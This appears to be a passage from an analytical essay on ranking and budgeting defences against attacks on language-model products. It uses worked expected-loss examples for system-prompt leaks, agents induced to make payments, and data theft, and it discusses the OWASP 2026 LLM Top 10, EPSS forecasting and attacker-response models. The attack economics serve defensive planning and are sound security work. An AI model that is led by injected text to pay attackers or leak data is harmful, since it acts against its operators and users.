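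|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking a system prompt | 1,000 | 60% | $20 | $12,000 |
| Inducing an agent to pay | 2,000 | 1% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Targeted data theft | 0.1 | 30% | $2 million | $60,000 |

The 0.1 means that the company expects one attempt in ten years.

Ranking the same threats by attacker payoff requires a few more assumptions. Suppose leaking a prompt earns nothing and costs nothing. A thief who gets an agent to pay keeps half of the $5,000, which averages $25 per attempt, and each attempt costs $5. Stolen data sells for $50,000, which averages $15,000 per attempt, but each attempt costs $20,000. A thief who wants money would therefore lose an average of $5,000 per attempt at data theft, so the rare attempts probably come from spies or from people who misjudge their chances.

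| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Prompt leak | Data theft | Payment |
| Attacker payoff | Payment | Prompt leak | Data theft |
| Loss per success | Data theft | Payment | Prompt leak |
| Expected loss | Payment | Data theft | Prompt leak |

Expected loss is the best of these rules for setting a budget, because it is the only one that ranks a prompt leak last for the right reason, which is that a thousand mostly successful attempts do little damage. Ranking by payoff correctly orders the threats by number of attempts but puts the $2 million theft last.

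The rule is only as reliable as its inputs, and the least certain input is often the most important. If the company faced 0.5 targeted attempts a year instead of 0.1, the expected loss from data theft would be $300,000, and data theft would rank first. The order changes at one attempt every six years, a rate that no company could distinguish from one every ten years using its own records. If attempts arrive at random, a company facing 0.1 a year has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in two years, and a company facing 0.5 still has a 37 per cent chance. Reporting a range of $60,000 to $300,000 would be more honest than ranking data theft firmly second.

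The loss figures also need checking. The $20 loss for a leaked prompt applies only if the prompt contained nothing secret. If a developer has put a password in it, the leak could lead to the $2 million theft.

### Ranking defences

A company should rank defences by the loss each avoids per dollar, because the biggest threat may be expensive to reduce and a smaller one cheap to remedy. The table continues the example with four possible defences, each considered on its own.

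| Defence | Yearly cost | Effect | Loss avoided | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the records the assistant can reach | $6,000 | Cuts the loss from a data theft to $500,000 | $45,000 | $7.50 |
| Have a person confirm new payees | $20,000 | Stops 80% of successful payments | $80,000 | $4.00 |
| Buy a better injection filter | $40,000 | Halves the success of payments and data thefts | $80,000 | $2.00 |
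| Make the system prompt harder to leak | $10,000 | Halves successful leaks | $6,000 | $0.60 |

The best purchase reduces the second-largest threat. If there are 0.5 data theft attempts a year, it avoids $225,000 and is still the best purchase, so the company can choose it without settling which threat is bigger.

Defences also overlap. Once the company has limited the records and required confirmation, the remaining expected loss is $20,000 from payments and $15,000 from data theft. The filter would then prevent only $17,500 of that loss, but it costs $40,000. If data theft were attempted 0.5 times a year, the filter would prevent $47,500, which just about justifies its price. A company should recalculate after each purchase, because scoring every defence separately will make too many of them look worth buying.

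### Making attacks less likely

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* applies similar reasoning to robust models, which developers train to resist manipulation. It defines risk exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. Robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

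Suppose a fraction p of a model's inputs are attacks, the ordinary model has accuracy A on normal inputs (A no longer stands for attempts here), and it falls for every attack. The robust model is less accurate by z, but attacks fool it no more often than normal inputs do. If a mistake caused by an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the two models do equally well, ignoring training costs, when

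z = pkA / (1 − p + pk)

This rearranges the researchers' starting condition. Their simplified equation omits a z, but their worked example is right. If all mistakes are equally harmful (k = 1), the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, then z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth having.

The researchers advise most companies against robust models because of this and the extra training cost. The advice depends heavily on k. If a mistake caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the company could give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. At a hundred times, it could give up almost 48. The researchers acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. In their example, a borrower who receives a loan by mistake returns it, but a fraudster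 moves it abroad. An agent that pays invoices probably has a high k as well.

Even so, a company may be able to lower p more cheaply than it can make the model robust. The researchers suggest requiring a credit card or an access key, adding hand-written rules, and changing the model often enough that an attack soon stops working. In one of their cases, a Chinese government office used facial recognition to validate invoices, and fraudsters obtained $77 million with stolen photographs and deepfakes. The office could have prevented this without a better face-recognition model by registering people in person and giving each of them a cryptographic key.

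For language-model products, a credit card check may discourage jailbreaks. Limiting whose text an agent reads is the equivalent measure against planted text. Some products give attackers all the access they need. Attackers could study the antivirus program Cylance on their own computers until they learned which strings of text made a malicious file look safe, and researchers discussing this case accept that robust methods were one of the few real options for defending it. A language model that customers download has the same problem.

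### OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, compared expert opinion with incident data for the first time in its 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the full ranking.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model act against its developer's intentions |
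| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The product reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from elsewhere is unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody tampers with training data or the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up too much computing or money |
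| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People or programs act on false output |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Instructions or tool descriptions leak |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in how the product stores and retrieves text for the model |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to assign a category. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because OWASP didn't want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

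Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP attributes the difference to defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident data.

The weights don't fully explain the final order. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 3.5 (three-quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11). Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on information disclosure. If both ranked it second, it would have scored 2 and finished first. OWASP must have combined the evidence in some other way, perhaps by using how many votes each risk received.

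### Does defence explain the low count?

OWASP's explanation is one of several possible ones. Defence can certainly hide a danger. Few people catch measles in a well-vaccinated town, for example, but the town would be wrong to stop vaccinating.

People may make few harmful attempts. Only 13 of the injections in the largest web scan tried to obtain data. If that is typical, serious incidents would be rare even without good defences, though email may be different.

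Many incidents involving injection may also appear under another heading, because injection is a method of attack, information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design flaw. If a planted email makes an assistant with too many permissions reveal a customer's file, the incident fits all three. The report may mention only the leaked file if the victim never found the email. If the classifiers gave each incident a single category, they would also have left out some injections that the reports did mention.

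The defence explanation also has to fit the other risks. Companies have worked for decades to prevent leaks of private data, yet information disclosure ranks high in the incident record. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti says systems are mostly undefended against instructions hidden in images, audio and video. If both are right, defences alone are probably not keeping the count so low, though limits on what a model can do after a successful injection may prevent some incidents that detection would miss.

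A more basic problem is that OWASP treats many recorded cases of misinformation as a sign of danger but few recorded injections as a sign of good defence. This reasoning could justify keeping injection first whatever the data showed. To test whether defence explains the low count, OWASP would need records of blocked attempts. If it does, well-defended products should be blocking many harmful injections, and similar products with weak defences should be suffering many successful ones. If harmful attempts are rare against both, low demand is the better explanation.

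Defence probably explains part of the low incident count, but a shortage of harmful attempts and the way incidents are classified could explain just as much. Even if OWASP is right, it has shown only that companies should keep their existing defences, and any additional money might do more good if spent elsewhere.

The list is also a poor forecast of attacks because it includes failures that involve no attacker. If a model invents a flaw in a company's code and an engineer spends three hours looking for it, the company loses money without being attacked. OWASP's main advice is to design the product so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. This makes sense under the expected-loss rule because it reduces the loss from many attacks without requiring anyone to predict which will come.

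### How well forecasts work for ordinary software

Defenders of ordinary software have also argued for years about how to rank threats, with much better data than defenders of language models have. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage exploitation would do to the affected system, but it doesn't estimate whether anyone will try. Many companies still fix flaws that score 7 or higher first.

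The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that sensors will detect attempts to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. It is a statistical model trained on past attempts, and its inputs include the flaw's age, the software's maker and whether exploit code is public. EPSS counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, so it predicts something close to what a forecaster of attacks on language models wants to know.

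FIRST, an international association of security response teams that maintains both systems, compared them using scores from 1 October 2023 and the attempts its data partners detected over the next 30 days.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of fixed flaws that were attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

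A company following the EPSS rule would have fixed about a twentieth as many flaws as one following the CVSS rule, and still covered 63 per cent of the flaws that attackers tried. A lower EPSS threshold would have caught more of them but required more fixes. The CVSS rule covered more attacked flaws mainly because it selected more than half of all flaws.

These figures are good evidence that data on attempts improves a ranking. However, the sensors detect mass scanning better than an attack on one company, so EPSS will probably underestimate the likelihood of the attacks that spies prefer. EPSS also leaves out what a particular company would lose, so a flaw with a 2 per cent chance of attack might deserve attention first if it is in the program that runs the payroll.

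Accuracy can also mislead when the event is rare. If attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of flaws, the ratio VulnCheck reported for the first half of 2026, a forecast that they will exploit none is right 98.6 per cent of the time but identifies none of the exploited flaws. FIRST therefore reports how many attacked flaws a rule covers and how much of the work was necessary.

### What a forecast for language models would need

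OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System rates how severe an AI flaw is, but not how many people will try to exploit it. To build something like EPSS, researchers would first have to decide what to predict. A software flaw gets an identification number and affects particular versions of a program, while an attacker can reword a prompt injection endlessly. A workable unit might be one technique used against one type of application in one month, such as hidden text in emails to assistants that can send mail.

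Forecasters would need a record of attempted attacks, including those that failed, and model providers hold most of it. Forecasters would have to separate real attackers from red teams and curious researchers, which the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) does only imperfectly for ordinary software. They would also need records of products that nobody attacked, which incident databases leave out.

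A provider could get a first estimate of how often attacks occur by having people check a random sample of its traffic, as *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* recommends every company do. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and found no attacks, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000, provided they could recognise an attack.

Earlier evidence suggests some useful predictors: who can put text in front of the model, whether the model can spend money, whether attackers can keep what they steal, and whether anybody sells a tool for the attack. Researchers should record the forecast in advance, score it against the attacks seen in later months, and compare it with a simple rule, such as assuming next month will look like this one. If the forecast is no more accurate than that rule, its extra detail doesn't help predict attacks.

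The rates of rare attacks would still be hard to estimate. A company that expects one targeted data theft attempt in ten years can't estimate the rate from its own history, but a hundred similar companies could by pooling their records. Together they would expect about 10 attempts a year if the true rate were 0.1 each and about 50 if it were 0.5, so one year of shared records could be enough to rank the threats in the example, provided that companies notice and report the attempts. A forecast for language models would start with far fewer examples than EPSS, which has thousands of attacked flaws to learn from every month.

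### Attackers who respond to the ranking

Multiplying attempts, success and loss is an old method in security. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, US agencies used a similar formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, to decide which sites to protect from terrorists. Cox (2008) criticised this formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*.

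One of his objections is that the three numbers may be related. Suppose the company's defences against data theft have a gap 30 per cent of the time, and a careful spy checks for the gap before trying anything. A red team that tests on random days will report a success rate of 30 per cent, which gives an expected loss of $60,000 a year. The spy tries once every ten years and succeeds each time, so the true expected loss is $200,000 a year. The formula would give the right answer if the company knew the success rate among real attempts, but it usually has only the red team's figure.

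Cox's deeper objection is that the probability of an attack depends on what the defender does, so a defender cannot estimate it before choosing a defence. In the example, having a person confirm new payees cuts the success rate of payment attacks from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A thief's average take per attempt falls from $25 to $5, which only covers the cost of trying. If thieves then give up, the measure prevents the full $100,000 loss rather than the $80,000 in the table.

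Thieves who used to target payments might also switch to stealing data. At $50,000, the data isn't worth the effort of stealing, but if its price doubled, an attempt would earn $10,000 on average. One extra attempt a year would add $600,000 to the company's expected loss, far more than the confirmation step saves. A published ranking could help the thieves by showing which targets the company considers less important.

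Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out how attackers would best respond to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss after that response. Such a model has to include attacker payoff, because it assumes that attackers pursue it. It therefore combines the payoff and expected-loss rules, using payoff to predict which attacks will be attempted and the victim's loss to determine how much those attacks matter to the defender.

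This approach needs a lot of information about what attackers want and know, and a wrong assumption could make its answer worse than the simple formula's. It is probably most useful against a few capable attackers who study their target. In mass attacks, people reuse old methods and rarely learn why they failed, so last year's attempts are a reasonable first guess at next year's, as long as the company checks again after changing its defences.

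### When one success would be catastrophic

A certain loss of $60,000 a year and a 3 per cent yearly chance of a $2 million theft have the same expected loss. A large company can reasonably treat them as equal. A small firm with $1 million in reserves can't, because a single theft would bankrupt it before its losses could average out over the years. It should spend more than the expected loss to prevent the theft, or buy insurance.

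For the worst harms there may be no insurer and no usable probability. If a model could help somebody do $1 trillion of damage, the expected annual loss would be $10 million at a probability of one in 100,000 a year, but only $1,000 at one in a billion. Ruling out the higher probability by observation would take about 300,000 years of records from comparable products without such an event, so the threat's rank would depend almost entirely on somebody's guess.

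*A Core Precautionary Principle* (Gardiner, 2006) defends choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under conditions adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters.

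The best-known objection comes from *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), which argues that a strong demand for precaution forbids every choice, because precautions carry risks of their own. A chatbot that refuses all questions about viruses would also refuse doctors and vaccine researchers. Gardiner's second condition partly answers this objection, because a company that would lose a great deal of value by being cautious doesn't meet it. Precautions that block a small set of extremely dangerous requests are therefore easier to justify than a ban on a whole subject.

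Deliberate mass harm is a realistic enough threat to qualify in some cases. Anthropic's reports of people using Claude for missile and drone software show that a few users will put sustained work into weapons. The reports don't show how likely a catastrophe is, but a company shouldn't wait for repeated incidents before acting on this kind of risk, because the first could be catastrophic.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* makes exceptions on less extreme grounds, recommending that governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models consider robust models despite the cost. Governments face other states with enormous resources, and banks offer attackers unusually large rewards. An attacker who tampers with a supplier's model may reach every customer who uses it. If 1,000 customers each estimate only their own expected loss, no estimate will show that all of them could be hit on the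 same day.
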